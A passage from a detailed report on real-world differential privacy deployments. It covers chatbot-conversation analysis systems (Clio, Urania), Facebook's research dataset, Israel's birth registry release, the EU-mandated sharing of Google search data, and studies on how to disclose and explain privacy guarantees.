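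Random sampling seems the best part of Anthropic's defense, because an attacker can plant any number of conversations but cannot make the sample include the target's conversations. Keeping the dates and questions secret is a less convincing defense against people who helped design the study, although Anthropic does review their questions and try them on public conversations first.

Before Anthropic announced the pilot, Ted objected in *Research highlight* that the company had presented Clio's design as safe in itself. He thought Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. Anthropic now publishes the summaries, so that reason no longer applies.

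### Urania, the formal alternative

Google researchers built *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), a system for the same task with a formal privacy guarantee. It adds noise when it groups the conversations, when it counts the conversations in each group, and when it counts the keywords that describe each group. Each conversation can contribute at most five keywords. A language model then writes the summary from the most common keywords without seeing the conversations, so it cannot weaken the guarantee.

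This loses a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each total below is the sum of the epsilons for all the steps, including an epsilon of 1 for creating the keyword list.

| Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|
| No noise | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest privacy setting to 300 at the strictest, and rare topics may have been affected most. Language models acting as judges still preferred the remaining summaries to those from the simplified Clio 62% to 70% of the time, but they gave both systems very low marks for describing individual conversations.

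Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a deliberately vulnerable version of Urania. At an epsilon of 25, 15% to 51% of the attack's confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. At an epsilon of 50, 58% to 100% were right. Knop and Liu (2025) had written in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* that the guarantee makes it "impossible" for the language model to reveal sensitive data. This claim is too strong because the protection depends on epsilon. Peter Kairouz, who co-wrote Cliopatra, also worked on Urania, but the comparison is unfavorable to Urania at the larger epsilon.

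Google has since used Urania at a far stricter setting. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2.1 million conversations with Google's Gemini chatbot at a total epsilon of no more than 0.04. Random sampling helps make such a small epsilon possible. If each conversation has a 1% chance of entering the sample, an analysis with an epsilon of 1.6 on the sample has an overall epsilon of about 0.04. The privacy unit is one conversation, so a person with 100 conversations could have a total epsilon of 4, which is still lower than in any of Liu and colleagues' tests.

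### Who could check the claims

A formal guarantee is easier to examine than a general promise, but outsiders could verify only part of what each company claimed.

| System | What outsiders could check | What they had to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple, 2016 | Noise and limits on their own devices | That Apple did not link reports on its servers |
| VaultGemma | The proof and the released model's behavior | That Google added the stated noise in training |
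| Clio | A copy rebuilt from the description, and later the published summaries | How Anthropic samples and filters real conversations |
| Urania on Gemini data | The proof | That Google's software follows it |

Apple kept its settings secret, but outsiders could check its noise more directly than Google's because Apple's software ran on their own computers. Tang and colleagues wanted companies to disclose such settings voluntarily and cited a proposal for a public registry of epsilons.

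Even a published proof does not guarantee that the software is correct. In the 2022 case study Debugging Differential Privacy, Florian Tramèr and colleagues audited open-source code for training an image classifier, whose designers had claimed an epsilon of 0.21. The auditors trained many copies of the classifier with and without one chosen image, then tried to tell the two kinds apart. They succeeded far more often than the claimed guarantee allowed, which meant that the true epsilon was at least 2.79. The code did not correctly implement the algorithm that the proof covered.

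An audit like this can show that a guarantee is false, but not that it is true. Knop and Liu measured how well an attacker could tell whether a particular conversation was in the data, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified version of Clio, so both looked fairly safe. But the Cliopatra attack then extracted medical histories from a fuller copy of Clio.

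## Data released to researchers and competitors: Facebook, Israel's birth registry and Google Search

Facebook, Israel's Ministry of Health and Google all had to prepare sensitive records for outsiders who wanted as much detail as possible. Facebook set the noise itself, and researchers learned how much it limited them only when they got the data. The Israeli ministry and its data users agreed in advance on how accurate the data had to be. Google chose a very strict filter for data that the law required it to share with competitors, and the strictness made the data less useful to them.

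### Facebook's shared links

In April 2018 Facebook promised to let academics study its influence on elections. Weeks earlier, the public had learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up Social Science One to select the researchers and arrange their access. Its main dataset would show which web links people saw, clicked and shared.

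A list of the links one person has shared can identify that person even without a name, so Facebook released only counts and added noise to them. Researchers also had to sign a contract and work inside Facebook's secure system, so the noise was an extra layer of protection against people the company had already vetted.

King and Persily had expected the preparation to take two months, but it took twenty. In 2019 the foundations funding the research threatened to withdraw. That December, Social Science One's European advisory committee complained publicly about the delays and doubted that the arrangement could work.

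The full dataset arrived in February 2020. It covered 38 million links that people had shared publicly about 100 times or more between January 2017 and July 2019, with counts by country, month, age group and gender. For the United States, it also divided users by political leaning.

Facebook's privacy unit was a single action, such as one person viewing or sharing one link. Protecting one action does little for someone who has taken thousands. Solomon Messing and colleagues write in the dataset's codebook that Facebook therefore added enough noise to protect all of a user's actions of any one kind, for 99% of users, with an epsilon of 0.45 and a delta of one in 100,000. Across all kinds of action together, the epsilon is about 1.45 for about 97% of users. The most active users, who make up the rest, have a weaker guarantee. Since a person's actions fall on different links, someone with four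 times as many actions has twice the mu.

These settings are strict compared with those used for the census or Google's keyboard models. The noise was greatest for views, with a standard deviation of 2,228 compared with 14 for shares, because people see far more links than they share.

If 300 young men in a small country saw a link in a given month, noise of that size gives the published count about a 45% chance of being negative. If a researcher adds up the counts for 100 such groups, the noise in the total has a standard deviation of about 22,000. The data could still support studies of widely seen links, but not of small countries or rare stories.

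### The correction for Facebook's noise

Noise also biases some analyses that use plenty of data. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether links with more views attract more false-news reports. The noise spreads out the view counts without changing the reports, so the relationship looks weaker than it is. If V is the variance of the true counts and σ² the variance of the noise, an ordinary regression finds on average only

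V / (V + σ²)

of the true slope. When the true counts vary as much as the noise does, the researcher finds half the real effect.

In the journal Political Analysis, Georgina Evans and Gary King showed how to correct this bias. Facebook had published σ, and the variance of the noisy counts estimates V + σ². A researcher can subtract σ² from that variance to estimate V, then divide the slope by the fraction above. In the example, a measured slope of 0.2 becomes 0.4. Its standard error also at least doubles, so the correction removes the bias but cannot recover the lost precision. Evans and King released free software for the method.

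The correction was possible because Facebook published the noisy counts unaltered, including the negative ones. The Census Bureau's post-processing made its tables look more sensible but made the remaining errors much harder to model. Facebook's approach suited statisticians better. However, it required every researcher to learn a new method, and it didn't help anyone who needed one small count.

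In September 2021 researchers learned of a much worse problem, unrelated to the noise. The dataset left out about half of Facebook's US users, those whose political leaning Facebook could not determine. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino had found that the dataset's figures did not match a report Facebook published that August on its most viewed content. Facebook then admitted the omission, apologized and blamed a technical error.

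Researchers had spent more than a year and a half correcting for noise of a known size in data that was missing half of the American users. No formula could correct for the missing users, because people with no clear political leaning probably share different links from everyone else. The privacy guarantee still held, but it had never covered the accuracy of the underlying data.

### Israel's acceptance criteria

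In February 2024 Israel's Ministry of Health published data on 2014 births from its national registry of live births. Shlomi Hod and Ran Canetti, who designed the release with the ministry, describe it in Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births. The published file contains artificial records with six fields: the month of birth, the baby's sex and weight, the length of the pregnancy, and the mother's age and number of births.

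Before the release, health officials, medical researchers and privacy experts agreed on acceptance criteria. Some limited the error in counts, averages and the results of common analyses. Another, which Hod and Canetti call faithfulness, required that nearly all the artificial records could be paired with similar real records. Doctors would have little use for a file with accurate totals if it also contained implausible records, such as one of a full-sized baby born at 25 weeks of pregnancy.

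The Census Bureau also worked with users on an accuracy target, but only after several rounds of demonstration data had provoked complaints. In Israel, everyone knew the acceptance criteria before the release, and a dataset that failed them would not be published.

To make the artificial records, the team used an algorithm called PrivBayes, which works in three steps:

1. It looks for fields that depend on each other, such as weight and length of pregnancy, using a noisy measure of how closely they are related.
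2. It adds noise to tables of how often their values occur together.
3. It draws new records from the noisy tables.

The team had to choose settings for PrivBayes and decide how to group values such as weight. If an institution tries many versions, compares each with the real data and publishes the best, its choice reveals something about the real records. Reporting only the epsilon of the published version therefore understates the total privacy loss.

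Hod and Canetti included this choice in the budget, using a theorem by Jingcheng Liu and Kunal Talwar. Suppose a program picks a version at random, creates a dataset, checks it against the criteria with some noise, and starts again if it fails. Let each attempt have a pure epsilon of ε₁. The probability that the program eventually publishes a particular dataset y is

P[an attempt produces y and passes] / P[an attempt passes].

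One person's record can change the top of the fraction by a factor of at most e^(ε₁), and the bottom by the same factor. The fraction can therefore change by a factor of at most e^(2ε₁), however many attempts fail, so searching for a good version adds the same privacy loss as one additional attempt.

The total epsilon was 9.98. Under the theorem, the total is twice the epsilon of a single attempt, so each attempt, including the noisy check, could use 4.99. The ministry could describe only approximately how well the data met the criteria, because exact results would also have leaked information.

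An epsilon of 9.98 is just under the customary limit of 10. At this level, an attacker with a 1% false-alarm rate could in principle detect that a particular birth was in the data 99.995% of the time, although a real attack would probably do much worse. Agreeing on accuracy criteria made the data useful and the privacy accounting honest, but it did not lead to a strict privacy setting.

The Israeli case was also much easier than the census. It involved one table for one year, and the ministry could bring representatives of its main users into the design. Census data has too many users for that. Still, counting the selection against the privacy budget is good practice at any scale, and the Census Bureau avoided having to do so only because it tuned on 2010 data.

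### Google's first search dataset

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law for very large platforms, requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Article 6(11) covers what people searched for, which results they saw and clicked, and how Google ranked those results. Google must anonymize the searchers' data.

In March 2024, Google began offering a dataset that included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. Google released figures about a result only if at least five signed-in users had seen it in the same quarter, with further conditions on country and device.

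Google's thresholds removed nearly all unusual queries because people phrase their searches in so many ways. According to the trade publication PPC Land, which reviewed most of the European Commission's 300-page decision, 80% to 90% of distinct queries over 13 months were each entered by only one user. Google told the Commission that its thresholds removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries and 30% to 40% of total search volume. Francis and Dewes (2026), in *A Counterproposal to Google's Approach to Anonymizing Search Data*, put the losses at more than 99% and 42%.

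Rival search engines can already answer common queries, so they wanted Google's data for the rare ones. A full quarterly dataset cost between €1.6 million and €9.9 million. Only one company licensed the data, and it had acquired only a small sample. David Evans, a computer scientist quoted in slides from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026), doubted that anyone hoping to release "high utility data" would choose Google's method.

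Google had an obvious commercial reason to choose a strict threshold. This does not prove bad faith, since releasing fewer rare queries also reduces the risk to privacy. But Google stood to gain from excessive caution, whereas Facebook's researchers had to bear the effects of too much noise. Damien Desfontaines, who once led Google's anonymization consulting team and whom the Commission paid to help design an alternative, is harsher. He writes in *How and why Google will share anonymized search data with their competitors* that Google could have done much better if it had wanted to.

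### DuckDuckGo's counterproposal

Dewes is a privacy engineer at DuckDuckGo, a search engine that would benefit from the data. He and Francis, a privacy researcher, argued in April 2026 that a rare query does not necessarily identify the person who typed it. Perhaps only one person has ever typed "Do Kellogg's or General Mills products contain GMO ingredients?", but millions of people could have.

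They proposed testing the parts of a query instead of the whole. Software would first remove queries that contain phone numbers, street addresses and similar details. It would then remove any query with a word that few people use, which should catch passwords and unfamiliar kinds of identifier. Finally, it would make details of language, country, device and approximate time less precise until at least 1,000 users shared the same combination.

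On a sample of DuckDuckGo's own searches, the filters removed fewer than 5% of distinct queries, and they caught every problematic query that Francis and Dewes had found by reading through thousands. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a reader can only spot queries that look dangerous, and an attacker may know facts that make an ordinary query revealing.

Francis and Dewes were right to reject differential privacy. A differentially private dataset must look nearly the same whether or not any one person searched, so it can almost never include a query that only one person typed. They instead cited an epsilon of about 40 for the US census as practically no protection. That example is weak because the total is unconfirmed and a single converted epsilon understates the protection Gaussian noise gives.

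### The two-hour attack

The Commission's draft rules of April 2026 resembled DuckDuckGo's proposal. They required every word or name in a query to appear in the searches of more than 50 signed-in users, and at least 50 users to share the same language, location and device type.

Google responded that its red team, staff who simulate attackers, had re-identified users in less than two hours. Sergei Vassilvitskii, a Google scientist known for work on differential privacy, took the warning to the Commission. Wolters Kluwer's *Unique Does not Mean Identifiable* (2026) points out that Google did not publish the method, so outsiders could not check the claim.

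According to the Commission's decision, Google spent at least two months testing the draft on a week of Irish search data, with 10 to 15 engineers, outside experts and a great deal of computing power. The two hours refer to one part of that work, in which the team re-identified several people. Google looked for the worst cases and left out the contracts and security controls that would restrict a real recipient.

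The Commission judged the attack against a different standard. It considered the remaining risk too high only if an attacker could do one of the following:

- choose a particular person and, with significant probability, find some of their searches with high certainty
- choose a search at random and, with significant probability, identify who made it with high certainty
- identify many people with high certainty using fairly simple methods

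None of Google's examples met this standard, according to the Commission. But the standard accepts that a few people may be identified, which would still harm them. The Commission also changed its rules in response to some of the findings. It removed the web addresses of advertisements, made locations much less precise and raised the 50-user minimum for shared details to 1,000.

The Commission's tests had limits too. Two outside experts tried to work out which searches came from the same person, since a linked history reveals much more than a single query. They used a language model to propose 30,000 groups of searches, then examined the five most sensitive by hand. None directly identified anyone, but five is a small sample. In another test, the attack correctly linked searches on related topics as little as 10% of the time among 1,000 queries. For very similar searches among 5,000 queries,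 the success rate was about 50%, which the experts had first reported as 20% before Google caught the mistake.

Google's second proposal, in May 2026, would have replaced each rare query with the closest common one. The Commission objected that this would change what people asked. In its example, "bus from dundrum to red cow" becomes "dundrum to red cow", which omits that the person wanted a bus. The Commission calculated that fewer than 10% of distinct queries would keep their original wording over 13 months.

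Google also campaigned against the draft. It contacted more than 60 outside parties during the public consultation and later confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. The Commission says it judged every response on its merits.

### What the decision of July 16 requires

The final decision tells Google how to prepare the data each day:

1. Remove account names, IP addresses, exact times and other details that could link a person's searches. The date remains.
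2. Split each query into words and recognizable items such as full names, addresses and phone numbers. Remove the query unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for each part within a 13-month period. Parts that pass stay on the approved list for five years.
3. Remove queries longer than 95% of distinct queries in the same language. For English, Desfontaines puts the limit at between 50 and 75 characters.
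4. Replace the location with a region, typically of 150,000 to 800,000 people. If fewer than 1,000 signed-in users that day share the region, language and device type, use the country instead. If there are still too few, remove the record.
5. Link up to three searches by the same person if they clearly refine one another, for example when the person accepts a spelling suggestion.

The main thresholds compare as follows.

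| | Query text | Users who must share other details | Distinct queries removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2024 | 30 users typed the same query | 5 for each result | 90–100% |
| Francis and Dewes | Every word is common enough | 1,000 | Under 5% of DuckDuckGo's sample |
| Commission draft, April 2026 | More than 50 users for every part | 50 | – |
| Final decision, July 2026 | More than 50 users for every part | 1,000 | 10–20% |

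The 1,000-user rule is a form of k-anonymity, which requires every record to share certain details with at least k − 1 others. For 95% of users, the group sharing those details has at least 29,000 members, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

This formal property covers only region, language and device type, not the query itself. Suppose one person in Austria searches for "best climbing gym Vienna 2026". Every word is common, so the query passes, and the dataset contains it only because that person typed it. Its probability of appearing is 1 with that person's data and 0 without. No finite epsilon allows this difference, so the decision to include a query provides no differential privacy guarantee. Desfontaines acknowledges that the design was never meant to give a formal guarantee against every attacker, because that would have made the data largely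 useless for this purpose.

Lison, Sánchez and Stalla-Bourdillon (2026) had made the same objection to the draft in *Search Data, Privacy, and the Limits of Heuristics*. The rules test the words, the length and the other details separately, without counting how many people submitted the whole combination. They also found no justification for the figure of 50. The European Medicines Agency's reference point for medical data corresponds to groups of 11, but the members of each group share the whole combination. Lison and colleagues preferred true k-anonymity, with software altering rare records instead of deleting them. The privacy researcher Lukasz Olejnik also thought the draft's filters were inadequate for detailed records that several companies would receive every day.

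Wolters Kluwer's blog replies that a unique record need not identify anyone. The climbing query does not reveal who typed it. This is a good answer when the attacker starts with the dataset and looks for names, but it is less convincing when someone already knows what a friend searched for and wants to see which results the friend clicked. The final rules limit the damage by making that friend's other searches hard to find.

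The rest of the protection comes from contracts. A recipient must keep the data in a separate computing environment, delete it after 13 months, and never try to identify users or combine the data with other records. An independent auditor checks the recipient's safeguards before it receives any data and at least once a year afterward. These rules can deter a company that wants to keep its access, but they do little once a thief has copied the data.

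In a May 2026 letter about the draft, the chair of the European Data Protection Board, Talus (2026), warned that the measures might not be enough to anonymize data in other circumstances. She asked the Commission to monitor how well they work in practice.

Google appealed the order on September 29. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google appeals against EU order to share data* quotes Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, warning of "irreversible harm to user privacy". The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026) reports that Google also asked the EU's General Court to suspend the order in the meantime. Unless the court intervenes, sharing should begin in early 2027.

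Google will still control part of the filtering. It chooses the software that recognizes names and addresses from publicly available products, and a detector that is too sensitive could again remove useful queries. Google must explain its choice to the Commission and tell recipients every quarter how much each filter removed. But DuckDuckGo objects that rivals must pass outside audits while Google reports its own filtering figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*).

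## How guarantees have been disclosed and explained

The European Commission told Google what it must report about its filters, but institutions that use differential privacy have no common standard for disclosure. Apple kept its first epsilon secret, Facebook put its settings in a codebook, and the Census Bureau stated its privacy budget as both an epsilon and a rho. Researchers have since tried to settle what an institution should disclose and tested which explanations people understand.

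### The registry

In 2019 Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, proposed an "Epsilon Registry" with Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan. The registry would make public the settings that institutions had chosen. According to *We Need a Standard*, they had interviewed 11 people from seven organizations that used differential privacy, mainly about epsilon and the privacy unit. They also wanted institutions to publish the assumptions and subjective decisions behind their settings, so that others could learn from them.

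The start-up Oblivious began building a registry of differential privacy deployments in 2024 and launched it in September 2025 with OpenDP, an open-source project at Harvard. Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan (2025), in *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry*, describe the prototype they designed for it. They filled it with 21 real deployments, about half of the 42 that another survey had found in papers and blog posts, and based its fields partly on guidelines for evaluating privacy guarantees from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They cite the guidelines to show that protection depends on several choices, including epsilon, the privacy unit and the stage at which the system adds noise.

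An entry can have one of three levels of detail:

| Tier | What the entry discloses | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who released the data, when, where and for what use | 3 |
| 2 | Also epsilon or a similar parameter, the privacy unit, and the stage at which the system adds noise | 8 |
| 3 | Also invariants, composition, any tuning on the real data, the algorithms, and the reasons for each choice | 10 |

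Invariants appear only in Tier 3, so a Tier 2 entry for the census would include the privacy budget but not the fact that the state totals were exact.

Nanayakkara and colleagues asked 16 practitioners to use the prototype for about an hour each while thinking aloud. Ten learned something new about a system they already knew, such as how Apple budgets its emoji counts and what it uses them for. Participants wanted information the entries lacked, including the accuracy of the results, the size of the dataset, and more about the risks that had worried the institution. Some wanted an authority such as NIST to indicate which values of epsilon give strong protection.

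The practitioners tended to rate the more detailed entries as better, although the researchers had told them that the tiers measured only transparency. This gives institutions a reason to disclose more, but a weak guarantee with thorough documentation could also look better than a strong one with little documentation.

Several practitioners said they would use similar entries as a guide to choosing epsilon. One wanted to be among the strictest 5% or 10%, if accuracy allowed. Another worried that people would copy whatever was popular: "Why did we do this? Well, because everyone else was doing it." This concern is realistic because the limit of 10 for machine learning became customary in much the same way.

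Practitioners also saw reasons for an institution to stay out of the registry. Publishing the details takes time, gives critics and regulators something to use against the institution, and may reveal that it collects sensitive data at all. The researchers recruited all 16 practitioners through their own professional networks, and 14 had doctorates, so the study shows what specialists want from a registry but not whether anyone else could use it. In *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025), the same researchers propose adding explanations for policymakers, data users and the people whose data the systems protect.

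NIST proposed hosting the registry in a September 2025 draft, *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Howarth, Altman and colleagues, 2025), and took comments until December 5. A February 2026 presentation, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (2026), gives August 2026 as the approximate target for launching NIST's version, but whether NIST met it is unconfirmed. Under the plan, an editorial board would check that each entry is complete but would not judge the quality of the system it describes, so readers would have to decide for themselves whether an epsilon is acceptable.

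### The experts' label

A registry helps people who go looking for it. *We Need a Standard* proposes a label, modeled on the nutrition labels on food, that an institution could attach to its own data. The research team interviewed 12 experts from 10 organizations in 2024 and grouped the information they considered essential into nine categories:

- privacy parameters, such as epsilon and delta
- the privacy unit
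- the accuracy of the results
- the type of algorithm
- the algorithm's technical settings
- the stage at which the system adds noise
- the results of simulated attacks
- an interpretation of the guarantee in terms of risk
- other details, such as the purpose of the release

Seven of the experts thought that discussions of differential privacy often overlook the privacy unit. One hoped a label would make companies more precise, since some claim to protect each user when they actually protect each device. In an earlier case, a confusing statement about the unit led even specialists to think a guarantee was weaker than it was.

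The experts disagreed about how much to include on the label. One wanted it to show delta because an institution could otherwise hide a bad value, while another thought most readers didn't need it because institutions usually choose similar values. Some wanted to show accuracy because it affects whether people think sharing their data is worthwhile. Others feared that companies would use the accuracy figures to pressure people into accepting weaker privacy. The team's solution is a layered label that would let specialists find the details without showing them to everyone.

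The experts also did not agree on normal ranges for some of the values. A food label can compare the salt in a meal with a recommended daily limit, but a privacy label has no such limit. The study asked experts what to disclose but did not test whether readers would understand the resulting label.

### What common descriptions lead people to expect

Most people learn about differential privacy from a sentence or two in a company announcement or news story. Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, collected 76 such descriptions and sorted them into six themes, with one representative description for each. The six include statements that differential privacy is the gold standard, that it adds statistical noise, and that people face "almost no risk" when they join a dataset.

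These descriptions leave out when the system adds the noise. Apple used the local form, in which the devices add it. The Census Bureau used the central form, in which the institution collects exact answers and adds noise only to what it publishes. Central noise doesn't protect the exact answers from a hacker who breaks into the original database.

Cummings and colleagues first asked 1,216 American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine that someone had asked for their salary or medical records. The workers chose which leaks they would want to know more about before deciding whether to share them. About 60% chose sharing with other organizations, 52% chose hackers, and 41% chose published charts. Central differential privacy by itself protects only against leaks through published charts, which were among those the workers chose least often.

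In a second survey, 1,208 workers read one of the six descriptions or none, then judged whether each leak could happen. The table shows how much the "almost no risk" description multiplied the odds that a worker expected protection.

| Who or what might reveal the data | Effect on the odds | Does local noise protect? | Does central noise protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers | 2.6 | Yes | No |
| Police with a court order | 1.9 | Yes | No |
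| The organization's data analysts | 2.5 | Yes | No |
| Other organizations that receive the data | 2.3 | Yes | No |
| Published charts | 2.4 | Yes | Yes |

If 30% of people expect protection from hackers without any description, multiplying the odds by 2.6 raises that share to about 53%. In a system that adds noise centrally, that expectation is wrong unless the organization also uses encryption or other security measures. Even the accurate description, that the method adds statistical noise, roughly doubled the odds in every row except the one for police.

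None of the descriptions made people significantly more willing to share their data. An earlier experiment by Xiong and colleagues found that differential privacy did increase willingness, but it used longer descriptions, showed them again to people who misunderstood, and excluded anyone who still misunderstood. The two results are compatible if differential privacy reassures people only when they have learned what it does, rather than just seen it mentioned.

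### Putting epsilon into words

The descriptions that Cummings and colleagues tested also left out epsilon. As *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) points out, the protection can be anything from perfect to none depending on the value of epsilon, so people can't tell how strong it is from the name of the method alone.

In *What Are the Chances?*, Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of explaining epsilon with 963 Americans from the research recruitment website Prolific. Participants imagined that their company had asked whether they felt supported by their manager. In the scenario, they wanted to answer no, but the manager might retaliate and knew that everyone else would answer yes. The company would give the manager only a noisy count of the no answers.

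The true count is 1 if the employee answers no and 0 if the employee doesn't take part. The company adds Laplace noise with scale 1/ε, and the manager suspects the employee whenever the published count is above one half. If the employee answered no, this happens with probability

1 − ½ · e^(−ε/2).

If the employee did not take part, a report leads the manager to believe they answered no with probability ½ · e^(−ε/2). At ε = 0.5, the employee would read that 39 out of 100 potential reports would lead the manager to believe this if they did not take part, and 61 out of 100 if they did.

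Some participants read these odds as text, and others also saw them as a grid of 100 icons. A third group saw five sample reports for each choice, some with negative or fractional counts. Each person in these three groups saw an explanation for an epsilon of 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 4. There were also two comparison groups, one that saw no privacy protection and one that saw a good general description without epsilon.

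People who saw the odds did better on true-or-false questions about the risk than people who saw sample reports. They were also more likely to feel they had enough information than people who read the description without epsilon. The sample reports seem to have confused people, who felt less informed than those who read about the same survey with no protection.

None of the three explanations made people feel that they understood the protection better. But people were more willing to share after seeing any of them than after reading the general description, and less willing as epsilon rose. The response to epsilon is encouraging because it means people took the number into account when deciding. The overall increase in willingness is less informative, since even the confusing explanation produced it.

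Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, use the same example to answer a slightly different question: how sure could the manager become after seeing one report? If the manager starts with a belief p that the employee answered no, pure differential privacy keeps the new belief at or below

p / (p + (1 − p) · e^(−ε)).

The table compares the two answers for a manager who starts at 50%.

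| Epsilon | Reports out of 100 that raise suspicion, if the employee does not take part | The same, if the employee answers no | Highest possible belief after one report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48 | 52 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 39 | 61 | 62% |
| 2 | 18 | 82 | 88% |
| 4 | 7 | 93 | 98% |

All of these figures are correct, but an institution that wants its guarantee to sound stronger could quote 93% instead of 98% at ε = 4. A clear explanation has to specify whether the figure is how often an attacker guesses right or how confident the attacker can become.

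Delta complicates the second kind of statement. If the company's system has ε = 0.1 and a delta of one in 10 million, Kazan and colleagues prove only that the manager's belief stays between 48% and 52% at least 99% of the time. Readers might instead assume from the delta that the belief leaves that range only once in 10 million times.

### Metaphors, processes and labels

In *Models Matter*, Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2024) addressed the confusion between local and central noise. They first interviewed 24 Americans about draft explanations of how a nonprofit would protect medical records. Diagrams did worst. Five of the eight people who saw them called them confusing, and some thought a "privacy barrier" would stop hackers even though the diagram put the hackers on the same side as the data. Other participants compared the protection to encryption, which suggests that data are either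 locked or unlocked. One participant, who had seen a metaphor, compared the protection to finding a rotten egg without knowing which hen had laid it.

The researchers dropped the diagrams and tested the remaining formats in a survey of 698 people on Prolific:

- a metaphor, in which the system disguises the data
- a short account of the process, in which the system randomly modifies the data
- a label with one row for each group that might see the data
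- combinations of these

They compared each with the best text from Xiong's experiment. Half of the participants read about local noise and half about central noise, and everyone answered five true-or-false questions about possible leaks.

Every version with a label improved the score by about one correct answer out of five. The metaphor and the process description did not significantly improve it, alone or together. But people who read both had about 1.8 times the odds of feeling that they understood the protection. How well people thought they understood it was almost unrelated to their scores.

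The label alone did not increase trust in the nonprofit. Adding the short account of the process roughly doubled the odds of greater trust, and 76 people asked for more information about how the protection worked. People apparently want some idea of the method before they believe a list of its effects, even if the description doesn't help them predict those effects.

Smart and colleagues acknowledge that the label had an advantage because it listed the same five leaks that the questions covered. That seems acceptable if those leaks are what people need to know about. A more serious problem is that the label presents protection as all or nothing. Its wording, that certain people "will not be able to see" the reader's information, is reasonable for a small epsilon but would have been badly misleading for Apple's 2016 settings, which allowed an annual epsilon in the thousands. An institution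 with a larger epsilon would need to add the odds to the label, and none of these experiments tested that combination.

### The missing audience

All three experiments used paid online participants in the United States. Cummings and colleagues note that Mechanical Turk workers represent Americans aged 18 to 50 with some college education fairly well, but not older or less educated people. The situations were imaginary, and participants read the explanation more carefully than most people read a privacy notice. Only Smart and colleagues measured trust in the institution, with one question about a fictional nonprofit.

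The participants also played the role of people deciding whether to share their data. Most of the resistance to differential privacy in the census came from people who needed to use the data, and they would ask how far off a town's population count might be. *We Need a Standard* found only a few studies on explaining differential privacy to data users. In one, economists knew little about the method and doubted that anyone needed it.

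None of the experiments included a hostile audience or let an opponent respond to the explanation. Commerce Department officials have complained that noise is hard to explain. These results suggest that odds and labels would help explain it to ordinary readers, but they give no reason to expect that a better explanation would satisfy someone who objects to any deliberate error in official figures.

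### How epsilon 8 can be safer than epsilon 6

Specialists can also misread a guarantee by comparing only the epsilons. Gomez and colleagues show that when two systems use Gaussian noise but report different deltas, the one with an epsilon of 6 can be less private than the one with an epsilon of 8.

| Reported guarantee | Mu | Best detection rate with 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 6, δ = one in 100,000 | 1.31 | 37% |
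| ε = 8, δ = one in a billion | 1.26 | 35% |

The second system has slightly more noise, but its designers chose a much stricter delta, which raises the epsilon they report. If they had used a delta of one in 100,000, they would have reported an epsilon a little below 6. Because institutions often choose delta based on dataset size, two honest reports may not be comparable.

A single pair of epsilon and delta values understates the protection even when epsilon is small. In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning*, Kulynych gives the example of Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 2 and a delta of one in 100,000. Those two numbers alone would allow for an attacker who detects 88% of the people in the data with a 12% false alarm rate. The noise has a mu of 0.5, which limits detection to about 25% at the same false alarm rate.

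Gomez and colleagues want a guarantee to be short, rank systems correctly, and describe their protection accurately. A full table of epsilons and deltas is accurate but too long, while a single epsilon-delta pair is short but can rank systems wrongly or misdescribe their protection. They argue that mu meets all three criteria for most systems that train models with noise.

They check the accuracy of mu with a measure called regret. Regret is how far the reported guarantee falls below the curve showing the fewest people an attacker can miss at each false-alarm rate. For one image classifier, the regret was 0.1% for mu and about 21% for a single pair of epsilon and delta. They suggest treating mu as a complete description if the regret is below 1%. The reported guarantee would then overstate an attacker's advantage (the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate) by at most two percentage points.

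Mu also limits the success of attacks other than detection. If an attacker could guess someone's disease 5% of the time without the released data, their success rate with the data can be no higher than the detection rate at 5% false alarms. The same limit applies to reconstructing a record. When an institution publishes mu, readers can therefore work out the limit for any of these attacks.

Some systems still need a measure other than mu. Mu describes randomized response poorly, especially at low false-alarm rates. If a system has even a small chance of publishing someone's raw data, no finite mu describes it, so its designers should report the failure probability directly. Mu also means nothing to most people, and none of the comprehension experiments tested it. It works best when institutions use it to calculate the odds they show the public.

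### The census budget restated

The Census Bureau's redistricting data show how much the choice of number matters. Read as a pure epsilon, the announced 19.61 allows practically perfect detection. But the rho of 2.63 in the algorithm paper by Abowd and colleagues converts to

μ = √(2ρ) = √5.26 ≈ 2.29.

The best possible detection rate at 5% false alarms is then

Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) + μ) = Φ(−1.64 + 2.29) ≈ 0.74.

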